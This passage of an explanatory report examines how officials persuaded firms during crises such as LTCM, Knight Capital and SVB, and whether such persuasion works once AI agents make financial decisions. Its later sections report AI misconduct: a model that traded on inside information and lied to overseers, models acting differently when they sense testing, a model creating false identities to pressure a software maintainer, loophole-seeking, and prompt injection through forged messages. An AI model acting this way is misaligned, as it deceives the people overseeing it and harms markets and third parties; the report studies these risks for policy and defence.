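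| A credible consequence for refusing | Firms believe that a refusal will cost them something | South Korea: the German central bank said it would check renewals daily | LTCM: Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole refused to pay and still benefited |
| Shared facts | Firms have the same reliable information about the problem and about what the others are doing | LTCM: officials examined the fund's positions and brought its creditors together | First Republic: depositors learned only in late April how much money had left |
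| Freedom to depart from the normal rule | Someone inside the firm can set aside the limit, policy or model that would normally make it sell, withdraw or refuse | 1987: Citicorp lent securities firms several times its usual amount | Lehman: Barclays could not set aside the requirement for a shareholder vote |

The two LTCM meetings are the nearest thing here to a controlled test. The fund, the officials and most of the firms were the same on both days, but by Wednesday the executives had had a night to obtain authority. The comparison is imperfect because by then the fund was also a day from missing its margin calls and the rival bid had lapsed.

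Some conditions can help create others. In Vienna the shared interest came first. Six parent banks wrote to the European Commission in November 2008 to ask for coordinated action, so officials were partly answering their request. Shared facts can also change what a firm thinks its interest is. Haubrich cites Brian Leach, who helped oversee the winding-down of LTCM's trades, on why the fund's creditors wanted extra protection. They saw only its gross positions, whereas people inside the fund could see that many offset one another. A creditor who sees a debt of 100 but not the offsetting claim of 95, for example, will ask for far more collateral than the fund's true position justifies.

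The evidence is weakest for the last condition. The rule that stopped Barclays came from outside the bank, so the case is an imperfect test of freedom inside the firm. The failed rescues also lacked several conditions at once, so it is impossible to tell whether any one was decisive. LTCM's rescue succeeded even though firms could refuse without penalty. A penalty for refusing therefore helps, but a group can sometimes succeed without one if enough members have a lot at stake.

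### Should the Fed have stepped in for LTCM?

The 1998 rescue met most of these conditions, but critics still regard it as a mistake. The economist Kevin Dowd made this case in *Too Big to Fail?* (1999), a briefing paper for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. In the passages quoted by Haubrich, an economist at the Cleveland Fed, Dowd argues that the fund would not have failed even without the rescue and that the Fed exaggerated the danger to markets. He also argues that the rescue gave the fund's owners and managers a better deal than they would otherwise have had, and that it implied the Fed would prevent other large firms from failing too, which encourages reckless risk-taking.

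Dowd's claim that the fund would have survived depends on the rival bid from Warren Buffett's group. That bid would apparently have left the partners with nothing, while the deal arranged at the Fed left them 10 per cent. Dowd presumes that they turned Buffett down because they expected a better offer from the Fed's group. The chairman of the House banking committee went further in 1999, saying the government had been "in collusion with a group of private parties" against a private bid. McDonough had told the same committee in October 1998 that he could not imagine the partners had heard anything to encourage them to hold out, and that the Fed had, if anything, made them more likely to accept. The account that the bid failed over its legal wording supports McDonough, but it doesn't establish what the partners would have done if no other group had been waiting.

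Some evidence supports Dowd on the size of the danger. In *The costs and benefits of moral suasion*, Furfine (2001) asked whether other banks had been afraid to lend to the rescuers. Banks lend to one another overnight without collateral, and Furfine reconstructed these loans from payment records. For example, if one bank sent another $10 million on Tuesday and received $10,001,527.78 on Wednesday, Furfine counted a loan at 5.5 per cent a year. The data covered nine of the fourteen firms that rescued LTCM.

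In the days after the Fed became involved, these nine banks borrowed somewhat less than usual, but they also lent more and accepted lower interest rates to do so. Banks usually cut their lending when they cannot borrow. Furfine concluded that the nine were borrowing less by choice and that market participants never thought them likely to fail.

Lenders might instead have stayed calm because they expected the government to save any large bank. Furfine thought this unlikely. Under his assumptions about interest rates and losses, if a bank's chance of failing overnight rose by one in 20,000, a lender would have had to be more than 86 per cent sure of a rescue to keep lending.

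This evidence leaves open whether the Fed was right, because McDonough feared more than bank failures. He thought some credit and interest-rate markets might stop working for days. The data also leave out the four investment banks in the rescue, which relied on other kinds of funding. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that the probability of severe damage was "significantly below 50 percent but still large enough to be worrisome". Someone who accepts that estimate could still think it reasonable to arrange a meeting, since the effort is small compared with the damage from a market collapse.

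The Fed could have let the fund fail and then lent to the banks that suffered. Haubrich notes that this would have provided cash but might not have stopped the hurried sale of the fund's assets. McDonough told his colleagues that he preferred to intervene rather than trust the Fed to be good at damage control.

### Did the rescue encourage recklessness?

Greenspan told Congress that he did not see a significant increase in moral hazard, while McDonough said "we did increase moral hazard, but we thought it was appropriate". Furfine's data offer a rough measure. After the LTCM rescue, the interest rate that large, complex American banks paid for overnight loans fell by about 0.04 percentage points relative to other banks. Lenders may have decided that the Fed would now protect such banks, or they may have learned that these banks had avoided LTCM.

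The Fed also cut interest rates six days after the rescue and again in October. Its staff mentioned the near-failure when they set out the case for a large cut in September, but the committee chose a smaller one. If rate cuts follow trouble at large funds, risk-takers get some relief even when a rescue uses no public money.

Ten years later the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Bailout of Long-Term Capital ... A Bad Precedent?* that the financial crisis might have been less severe if regulators had worried less about protecting the fund's creditors. A reply published by the Council on Foreign Relations doubted this, arguing that if LTCM had failed and endangered a large bank, officials would probably have rescued the bank, and investors would have drawn the same lesson from a more expensive rescue. The reply is persuasive about banks but less so about hedge funds, whose lenders might have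 become more careful after a loss.

Haubrich concludes that the intervention, though limited, may have increased moral hazard. He advises looking for the least intervention that will work. By that standard, the Fed did better by providing a room than it would have by providing a loan, but Haubrich suspects it could have relied on the market even more.

### Who benefits, who answers for it and who pays?

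Officials tend to call the firms they know, which can favour insiders. Bankwatch accused the Vienna Initiative of regulatory capture, meaning that regulators had come to serve the firms they oversaw. It objected that the initiative had mobilised close to €33 billion of public funds, supposedly to support lending to small businesses and the rest of the real economy. Glocker and Url defend the initiative, pointing out that the borrowing countries took part in the talks, whereas the 1989 plan to reduce Latin America's debts was designed largely without the debtor governments. The banks also made their promises in public. A wider membership makes a private bargain less likely but takes longer to assemble.

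A request also leaves little for courts or parliaments to examine. Dowd complained that the LTCM rescue had greatly extended the Fed's responsibilities without approval from Congress. The Fed argued that it had spent no money and forced no one, and that its officials had answered questions in Congress eight days after the deal, but a hearing at that point could not change the outcome. In the euro area there was even less to examine, and researchers had to infer the pressure from banks' accounts. An official's presence also does not necessarily protect rival firms from competition law when they agree on terms.

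Firms that cooperate can end up worse off than those that refuse. After the LTCM rescue, the nine banks in Furfine's study paid almost 0.04 percentage points more for overnight loans, relative to other very large banks. Each had been borrowing an average of about $5.7 billion a day, so the extra cost would be around $2 million a year per bank. That is small compared with a contribution of $300 million, which they recovered. Lenders may also have been reacting to the banks' exposure to LTCM rather than their part in the rescue.

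The euro-area banks took a much larger risk. Domestic banks in the five countries bought their governments' bonds, which tied their survival more closely to that of the state. Their holdings reached 9 per cent of their total assets, while foreign-owned banks in the same countries reduced theirs. The banks that responded most to the governments' need for buyers included those with the least capital to absorb a loss.

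## How much time is left when software makes the decision?

In September 1998 officials had five days to deal with Long-Term Capital Management, from McDonough's first calls to the agreement. Software can shorten such an interval by moving money faster once a person has decided to move it, or by making the decision itself. Two events not caused by AI agents, one in 2012 and one in 2023, show how short the interval had become before firms began handing such decisions to agents.

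### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange launched a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code to take part. The Securities and Exchange Commission explained the failure that followed in a 2013 order against the firm.

The code ran on eight servers that split customers' orders and sent the pieces to the exchanges. A technician installed the new version on seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned this function on, so orders that arrived with the switch set started the old function on the eighth server. It should have stopped sending orders once a customer had all the shares they wanted. But in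 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted those shares, without retesting the old function, so it kept sending orders.

In the 45 minutes after trading opened at 9.30 a.m., Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing just 212 small customer orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The mistake cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

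Knight's staff had strong reason to stop the trading and did not need anyone else's agreement, but they could not stop it in time. From about 8 a.m. an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff did not usually read them. The firm had no written plan for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old function then started on those too. Knight had also set a limit on the size of the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders.

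Knight then had several days to find the new capital it needed to survive, and by Monday 6 August a group of investors had agreed to put in $400 million. Those talks went at about the same pace as the ones over LTCM. The software had left almost no time to prevent the loss, but people could still arrange a rescue because the firm stayed open in the meantime.

### Silicon Valley Bank's last two days

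Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invested in them. At the end of 2022 it held $173 billion of deposits, and 94 per cent of that money was uninsured. After the stock market closed on Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion of new capital.

On Thursday several venture capital funds advised the companies they had backed to move their money, and customers withdrew $42 billion that day. Spread over ten hours, that is about $70 million a minute. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday, which would have brought the total to more than four-fifths of its deposits. By comparison, the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April, estimated that Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days when it failed in 2008.

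Officials lagged well behind the depositors. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress later that month that supervisors learned the size of the outflow on Thursday evening. They worked with the bank overnight to find assets that the Fed could lend against, but SVB had not prepared to borrow on that scale and could not move its securities to the Fed quickly enough. On Friday morning the bank told supervisors about the $100 billion. California's banking regulator closed SVB within hours instead of waiting until the end of the business day, as regulators usually do.

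Corrigan also had a single night to respond in 1987, but the exchanges were shut, whereas SVB's customers could keep sending instructions after the bank's offices closed.

On Thursday the bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked venture capital investors on a call to stay calm, but the withdrawals continued. This was a poor test of persuasion, because Becker ran the troubled bank and could hardly act as the "honest broker" that Kent described. A request from officials might have worked better. The bank's ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion, and many of its other customers listened to the same funds, so the people officials needed to persuade were easier to reach than First Republic's depositors. But by the time officials knew how much depositors had withdrawn, the funds had already given their advice.

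Most of the money customers wanted to withdraw on Friday never left, because the bank closed before it had paid them. Customers could decide to withdraw and send the instruction in moments, but the payment took longer. An AI agent would make the decision and send the instruction faster, but the payment would still depend on the bank and the payment system.

On Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced that they would protect all of SVB's depositors. They used legal powers and public backing, and did not need the depositors' cooperation.

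### From days to minutes

| Event | First sign of trouble | When it was too late | Time between them | Time left once those in charge saw how serious it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM, 1998 | Early September, when the partners told the New York Fed that they were looking for capital | Thursday 24 September, when the fund would have missed its margin calls | About three weeks | Nearly four days, from the visit on Sunday |
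| SVB, 2023 | Wednesday evening, when the bank announced its loss | Friday morning, when the regulator closed it | Less than two days | One night |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 8 a.m., when the unread emails began | About 10.15 a.m., when the faulty trading ended | A little over two hours | Less than 45 minutes |

The last column matters most for persuasion, since officials must know there is a problem before they can ask anyone to wait. The times in it shrink from days to a night to minutes, but the three cases differ in more than their technology. Knight's problem was a fault inside one firm, with no group of creditors to bring together. The case shows how long a firm may need to regain control of its own software, which is only part of the time an official would need.

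Fast technology also doesn't always make a bank fail quickly. First Republic's customers could move money online too, but the bank survived for more than seven weeks after SVB closed. Online banking allowed SVB's depositors to leave in a day, but it wasn't why they wanted to leave. They were unusually well connected to one another, and nearly all of their money was uninsured.

### What agents are allowed to do in late 2026

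Most financial firms still keep AI agents away from the decisions that mattered in these episodes. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, reported in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly.

The best figures come from a survey of British firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It asked how much freedom firms gave their agents, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results:

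| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Take actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2 per cent is about two firms. That number comes from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. It also reports that fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year, and that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. The survey counts firms and provides little information about how much money an agent can move. An agent with "defined restrictions" might file documents, or it might shift cash between banks up to a set limit, which would matter far more in a run.

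The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole British financial system. In its latest assessment, the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the committee notes that agents have become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents have shown how hard they are to control, both singly and in groups. According to Business Quarter, the committee considers their use in systemically important functions limited so far. It also warns that widespread use could make deposits move faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent did what its owner intended, as with the ten lenders.

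The most specific warnings concern bank deposits. In *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech given in Milan on 16 November, Fed governor Barr (2026) discussed the AI agents that bank customers might use. He warned that even legitimate agents could accelerate bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Such a run could last minutes, according to a Hong Kong newspaper's report of the speech, 信報's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

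According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr described two things that might prompt an agent to move money. One is a sign of strain at the bank, to which an agent would react as SVB's customers did, but faster. The other is a better interest rate elsewhere, which could be harder for officials to deal with because deposit insurance does not stop anyone from looking for a better rate. Most people leave their savings where they are because moving them is a nuisance, but an agent could move them on the customer's behalf. A sound bank could then lose deposits quickly, and officials would have no false rumour to deny. The bank could raise its own rate, but it would then pay more to all the customers who had stayed.

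Others expect this to take time. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, an article in the trade newspaper *American Banker*, points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Breeden also found that consumers have so far mainly used agents for recommendations and completed the transactions themselves, though technology and payment companies are working to automate that last step. Banks have some control over the pace, and Business Quarter notes that some already restrict outside software's access to customers' accounts. Barr's speech suggests that these restrictions are under pressure. According to EconoTimes, major banks have found agents trying to act in retail accounts without any way to verify that the customer had authorised them.

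Firms may gradually give their own agents more freedom. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that firms trust AI with more important tasks once it has done simple, repetitive ones well. They doubt promises that a person will always make the big decisions, because a firm that removes the person can act faster than its rivals. The argument is plausible, but for now the large trading firms, which compete on speed and can afford the best models, still reserve trading decisions for people.

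### A model in which some investors always get out

Danielsson and Uthemann also built a mathematical model to show how AI agents could make a run more likely. In the model, a large number of investors must each either stay or leave. The financial system can survive if the share who leave is below a threshold called its resilience, θ (theta). If θ is 0.35, for example, a crisis occurs once 35 per cent of investors have left.

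An investor who stays pays c, such as the cost of financing a position, and receives b if there is no crisis. The investor therefore gains b − c without a crisis and loses c in one. An investor who leaves neither gains nor loses anything.

Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor has an estimate that may be slightly off, and leaves if it falls below some cut-off. The solution comes from considering an undecided investor, whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. This investor can't tell whether the others are more or less worried, and so treats every share of leavers, from none to all, as equally likely. For this investor, the chance that fewer than 35 per cent leave is therefore 35 per cent and, more generally, the chance that the system survives is θ.

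Staying therefore earns this investor bθ − c on average, which is zero when θ equals c/b. This value is the threshold θ*, and a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below it. If staying costs half of what it pays when things go well, θ* is 0.5, and any system with resilience below 0.5 will suffer a run.

The next step is to let some investors leave more easily than others. A person who tries to leave succeeds with probability p, because people are slow and may find that the chance has gone. A person who fails is in the same position as one who stayed. AI agents always succeed, and they make up a share µ (mu) of all investors. The threshold becomes:

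θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − µ)p + µ]

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. Suppose c/b is 0.5 and people succeed 60 per cent of the time.

| Share of investors that are AI agents (µ) | Share who would get out if everyone tried | Threshold (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

A system with a resilience of 0.38 is safe if all its investors are people, but has a crisis if half of them are agents. The agents in this example are no more nervous and no better informed than the people, whose slowness had been protecting the system. The agents make it more fragile only because they are sure to get out, which gives everyone else more reason to leave.

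The size of the effect depends on how slow people are. If they succeed 90 per cent of the time, replacing all of them with agents raises the threshold only from 0.45 to 0.50. This suggests that agents would make the least difference where customers can already withdraw with a few taps on a phone, and the most where leaving takes calls and paperwork.

Danielsson and Uthemann treat better information as a separate effect that bears more directly on how much warning officials get. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the system's true resilience is 0.55, so it will survive. If investors' estimates can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, a quarter of them leave anyway. If the estimates can be wrong by only 0.01, nobody leaves. At a resilience of 0.45, three-quarters leave with the larger margin of error and everyone leaves with the smaller one.

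Better information prevents some needless withdrawals from sound systems. But officials can also learn from those early withdrawals that something is wrong. With very accurate agents, officials might see no unusual withdrawals until the system had weakened slightly too far, and then see everyone leave.

The model includes no officials and no passage of time. All the investors decide once, at the same moment, and nobody can contact them beforehand. The model represents speed only as the certainty of getting out, so the rise from 0.30 to 0.50 measures how much stronger a system would have to be to avoid a run, not how long the run would take. Danielsson's forecast of crises lasting minutes or hours is a judgement about how AI behaves and does not follow from the formula.

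The model also leaves out the queue, so its agents always get out, even when every investor is an agent and all of them leave together. In the example of the ten lenders, the firm had only enough money for seven, however fast the lenders were. The advantage agents have over slower people disappears when every investor is an agent. The bottom row of the table is therefore the least realistic, and the model is more useful for a market with both agents and people.

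The formula also does not show whether real AI agents would act like these investors, which researchers have begun to test in experiments. It assumes that the payoffs are fixed, but an authority could change them in advance, for example by setting up central bank lending that starts automatically.

### Is this algorithmic trading again?

A sceptic could say that finance has already faced this problem. Computer programs have traded faster than people for decades, and in 2012 Knight Capital's program was too fast for its own engineers to keep up with. Markets still work, and exchanges have adapted.

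Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge research showing that algorithmic trading usually makes it easier to buy and sell, and they agree that trading halts have contained the price swings linked to high-frequency trading, in which programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. But they point out that these programs usually have narrow goals and trade a single security or a few closely related ones. Even so, such programs contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices. An AI agent could pursue a broader goal across many markets, learn how other traders respond, and change its strategy as conditions change.

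They also suggest that an agent might anticipate a trading halt and get around it by using another market. As evidence that AI can take unexpected routes to a goal, they cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model was told to obey securities law and maximise profit. When it received inside information, it traded on it and then lied to its overseers. This shows that a model may break a rule it was told to follow, but they give no example of an agent getting around a halt in a real market. Officials' warnings are also mostly about what might happen. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, thinks trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile. Barr said in the same month that autonomous trading by generative AI was not yet widespread.

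The sceptic is right about speed. A trading program from 2012 could already act faster than any official could pick up a telephone, so a faster one would make little difference to persuasion. But software can now make other kinds of decisions. High-frequency programs choose when to buy and sell securities. The decisions that officials influenced in 1987 and 1997, about lending to securities firms and to Korea, required someone to read accounts, follow the news and judge what other lenders would do. A fixed program could not do that work, so people did it and officials knew whom to call, but an AI agent can do at least some of it.

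If firms handed such decisions to software, the time officials had to respond would depend heavily on the contract. An agent that decided in one second to pull out of Korea would still have had to wait for the loan to fall due, and officials could have used those weeks to reach the agent's owners. A bank deposit or an overnight loan gives officials no such delay.

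## Can officials still persuade when an AI agent decides?

Even an official who has time to act before the money leaves must first work out whom to ask. In 1997 the bankers the New York Fed contacted could weigh the request, change their bank's decision and answer for it afterwards. When a firm uses an AI agent, the agent makes the decision, the firm answers for it, and another company may have built the underlying model, so an official could approach any of the three.

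| Recipient | What an official could ask | Channel | Why the request might work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Leave the money in place until a stated time | A public statement, or a message that the firm lets the agent read | The firm has told the agent to give weight to such requests, or the message changes what the agent expects others to do |
| The firm | Change the agent's instructions, or take the decision back | A call to an executive | The firm answers to regulators and courts and has a reputation to protect |
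| The model supplier | Change how the model treats official requests in general | Talks with the company | The supplier wants the goodwill of governments and of its customers in finance |

### Why penalties may lose their grip

Economists describe bank supervision as a principal–agent problem. The supervisor (the principal) relies on a bank (the agent, here not a software agent) whose interests differ from its own and whose actions it cannot fully see. It uses rewards and penalties to bring the bank's interests closer to the public's. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that AI adds a second problem of the same kind, because the bank relies on a system whose workings it cannot fully see. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, call the combination principal–agent–AI,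 in which the supervisor has to control the bank and both have to control the bank's AI.

A supervisor's usual tools can influence a bank but not its AI agent. Danielsson, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, writes that penalties, reputational damage and bonus clawbacks have no effect on an algorithm. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, similarly contrasts a trader, who risks dismissal or prosecution for breaching a limit, with an AI system, which responds to its objective, training, operating constraints and the information it receives.

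If an AI agent made the decision, officials would lose much of what made their earlier requests work. The Fed supervised some of the firms that met at the New York Fed in 1998, and their executives would have to deal with McDonough again. An agent whose only objective was to protect its firm's cash would ignore these facts unless someone had told it to consider them.

Persuasion also depends on people to fill in what a request leaves out. Danielsson and Uthemann recall EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that beat its human opponents in a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. No rule forbade this because nobody had thought one was necessary. Similarly, a banker who agreed to keep lending to Korea would have understood that the Fed did not want the bank to dump its Korean bonds, but an agent might renew the loan and sell the bonds. Today's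 language models are far better than EURISKO at working out what people mean, but an agent strongly instructed to protect its firm would still have a reason to look for such loopholes.

Officials would also learn less from their calls. Danielsson and Uthemann write that in the worst crises, the people in the room share information they had kept confidential or never put into words. When McDonough called the large firms in September 1998, all of them brought up LTCM unprompted. A treasurer who has left the monitoring to an agent may have no such worry to pass on, and may be unable to explain why the agent has started to withdraw money.

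### Asymmetric understanding

Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, presented his paper to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2026. It describes a more basic difficulty that he calls asymmetric understanding, in which AI agents can predict people better than people can predict the agents. Most bargaining involves what economists call asymmetric information, where one side knows facts that the other does not, but both have the ideas they need to discuss them. Two bond traders may disagree about whether interest rates will next rise or fall, but both know what a rise is. People can reduce this kind of asymmetry by sharing facts.

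By his definition, someone understands a subject well enough for a particular question if a deeper, correct explanation would not change their answer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before a scientist explained in 1971 how it worked, and the explanation did not change how they prescribed it. Understanding is asymmetric when an agent understands people well enough, in this sense, to predict how they will respond to events, but people's best account of the agent falls short of that standard and leads them to misread what it does.

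Brunnermeier illustrates this with the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. AlphaGo had no hidden information, since both players could see the whole board, but it evaluated the position in a way the experts could not yet follow. The asymmetry disappeared once they worked out the logic of the move, too late to help Lee.

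Central banks could find themselves in Lee's position. Their speeches, minutes and past decisions are public, and AI developers can train models on them. Officials have no comparable record of how a market full of agents will behave. They normally learn about markets from prices. If a bank's shares fall sharply, they infer that investors have heard bad news about it. That inference requires a rough idea of how investors turn news into trades, which officials may not have if the investors are AI agents. Brunnermeier adds that agents could manoeuvre a central bank into lending, and that officials might realise this only afterwards. An official would need to know whether the trouble was a panic or a manoeuvre before asking anyone to stay calm.

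Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, not a forecast, and he thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks. Ann Saphir, who covered the meeting for Reuters, found central bankers more concerned with more immediate problems. But Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said papers framing stark alternatives could help the discussion.

A financial crisis may also be harder for an agent to learn than Go. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself under fixed rules. According to a database that Danielsson and Uthemann cite, a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. Governments also sometimes change or suspend the rules during a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann add in their 2025 paper that nobody can predict how future politicians, bank executives and central bank governors will act. Agents might therefore read an interest-rate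 announcement extremely well and still predict poorly what officials will do in a run. Officials would then have reliable information about their own intentions that the agents lacked.

### Calling the firm that runs the agent

Brunnermeier accepts that organisations remain accountable for the AI they build or use, even if they can't explain its decisions. Authorities still treat the firm as responsible, and the Securities and Exchange Commission acted against Knight Capital although nobody at the firm had wanted the trades. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from the large economies, has called on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). The governor of Ireland's central bank, Gabriel Makhlouf, has said that bank directors need enough expertise to judge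 AI's limits and must keep responsibility for decisions clear, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Governor Urges Clear Accountability as Banks Weigh AI* (2026).

Penalties can still influence the people who set up the agent. The prospect of a fine may lead a bank's board to limit what its agent can do, or to have it give weight to official requests. But the board has to do this before the crisis, and it can only prepare for what it foresees. Danielsson's argument is most persuasive for decisions that nobody at the firm expected the agent to face.

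Even a careful board may give an instruction that fails to achieve its purpose. Brunnermeier's example is value-at-risk, a common measure of how much a firm could lose. One version gives the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on 99 days out of 100. Suppose this figure is $10 million for two portfolios, but on the hundredth day one would lose $12 million and the other $500 million. An agent told to earn as much as possible within a value-at-risk limit will choose the more dangerous portfolio if it pays slightly more.

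Once a crisis has begun, the official's call has to reach someone who can change what the agent does. The treasurer may have the authority to renew a loan but lack the technical access to alter the software, so the request must pass through at least one more person. Technical access may not be enough either, since Knight's engineers had it and at first made their fault worse. A call to the firm could therefore work for a loan due at the end of the month, but probably not for deposits that an agent can move at once. Checking that the caller is genuine is easier, because a treasurer with doubts can ring back on a known number in a few minutes.

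### Appealing to the agent directly

Software can already read what officials publish. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has a tool called MILA that classifies sentences from the European Central Bank's press conferences by whether they lean towards higher or lower interest rates. SEACEN's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy* warns that AI tools can spot inconsistencies in a central bank's speeches immediately, and that investors will trade on them within seconds.

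Not every AI agent could read an appeal, however. Brunnermeier distinguishes agents built on language models from systems that learn to maximise an explicit score, such as trading profit. If a score-maximising system takes in only prices, an official's statement can affect it only after other traders have reacted and moved those prices.

A language model that reads a request also needs a reason to act on it. Its firm could give it one by telling it to weigh official requests, but a request might also matter to an agent without that instruction. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that an agent deciding whether to run will take the central bank's expected response into account, and may run early if the authorities seem unprepared. Reliable news about that response could therefore keep the agent from running, even if its only objective is to protect its firm's money.

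Each of the ten lenders can safely stay if no more than one other leaves. Suppose one lender's agent knows that eight of the other nine firms have told their agents to comply when an official asks them to wait. At most one other lender will then leave, so the agent should stay even if it has no such instruction itself. If it knows of only seven such firms, two others might leave, and staying could cost its firm money. An official's request can therefore work on a purely self-interested agent, but only if the agent has good evidence that nearly all the others will comply, which the official's word alone may not provide.

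An agent could read an official request in a second, but officials may take much longer to write one. In 1987 the Fed's staff needed most of a night for one sentence. Authorities could draft some messages in advance, though they might not know the facts they want to include until the day itself. An agent also cannot go beyond the permissions its firm has given it. If it must withdraw whenever a borrower's credit rating falls, an appeal will fail unless the firm has allowed for exceptions.

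Officials' wording would matter more with AI agents than it does with people. GlobalCapital's *Central bankers anticipate talking to robots* observes that three human investors may react differently to the same statement, while three robots with the same technology may tend towards one interpretation. A single awkward phrase could then mislead many firms at once. Agents might also draw conclusions simply because officials had spoken. McDonough flew to London in 1998 because he feared what traders would infer if he stayed. Anyone who reads a public request to leave money in a bank learns that the authorities are worried about that bank.

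Officials used to avoid this problem by making their requests in private. That would be harder with an agent. A firm that uses the most capable models sends its data to the supplier, as Danielsson notes, so an official's confidential message might reach the supplier too.

Even if an agent waited when asked in a rehearsal, a firm could not be sure it would do the same in a crisis. In controlled studies that Brunnermeier cites, some models behaved differently when they had signs of being tested or monitored. Asking the agent what it plans to do would also prove little, because its answer would be what Brunnermeier calls "cheap talk", a statement that requires no sacrifice to make.

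### Forged official messages

If agents followed official messages, someone would have a reason to forge them. A trader could send rivals a false request to wait, then sell while they held back. A hostile state could send a false notice that regulators were about to close a bank.

People forged market news long before AI. Danielsson recalls the Great Stock Exchange Fraud of 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead. Prices in London rose until the hoax was discovered. Danielsson argues that a convincing deepfake, a fake recording or video made with AI, could now take only seconds to spread a report that a bank is failing. Withdrawals might begin before anyone knew whether the report was true.

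An AI agent could produce the forgery without anyone asking for it. Brunnermeier describes a British government test, reported in August 2026, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. The testers had switched off safeguards, and the case did not involve finance, but it makes it harder to assume that only human criminals would forge messages.

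Digital signatures offer a partial defence against forged messages. A central bank would keep one key secret and publish a matching one. It would use the secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of a message, and anyone could use the published key to check that the signature matches the text. If a forger changed a single word, the check would fail. The check takes a fraction of a second, so it need not slow an agent down. A firm should run it in ordinary software before the message reaches the language model, because instructions hidden in a text can mislead the model. Brunnermeier warns that this, called prompt injection, could cause an unauthorised trade or transfer.

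A signature shows where a message came from, but as Brunnermeier points out, it doesn't show that the message is true. In 2008 the Wall Street executives heard Paulson rule out a Lehman bailout in person and still had reason to doubt him, which a signature could not have changed.

Officials would also need to know whom they were addressing. Banks cannot always verify an agent's identity, let alone confirm that its customer gave permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026). In 1997 William Rhodes could assure the Japanese banks that others would renew because he knew whose promises he was passing on. An official collecting promises from depositors' agents could not honestly give that assurance.

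### Going to the model supplier

Danielsson and Uthemann expect most institutions to get their AI from a handful of suppliers. Officials might therefore influence hundreds of firms' agents by talking to a few companies. Brunnermeier suggests working with AI companies to shape the models that financial firms use. He cites as a precedent Basel II, a set of international banking rules from 2004 that let banks calculate some of their capital requirements with their own models. Supervisors vetted those models, and could vet AI models in a similar way.

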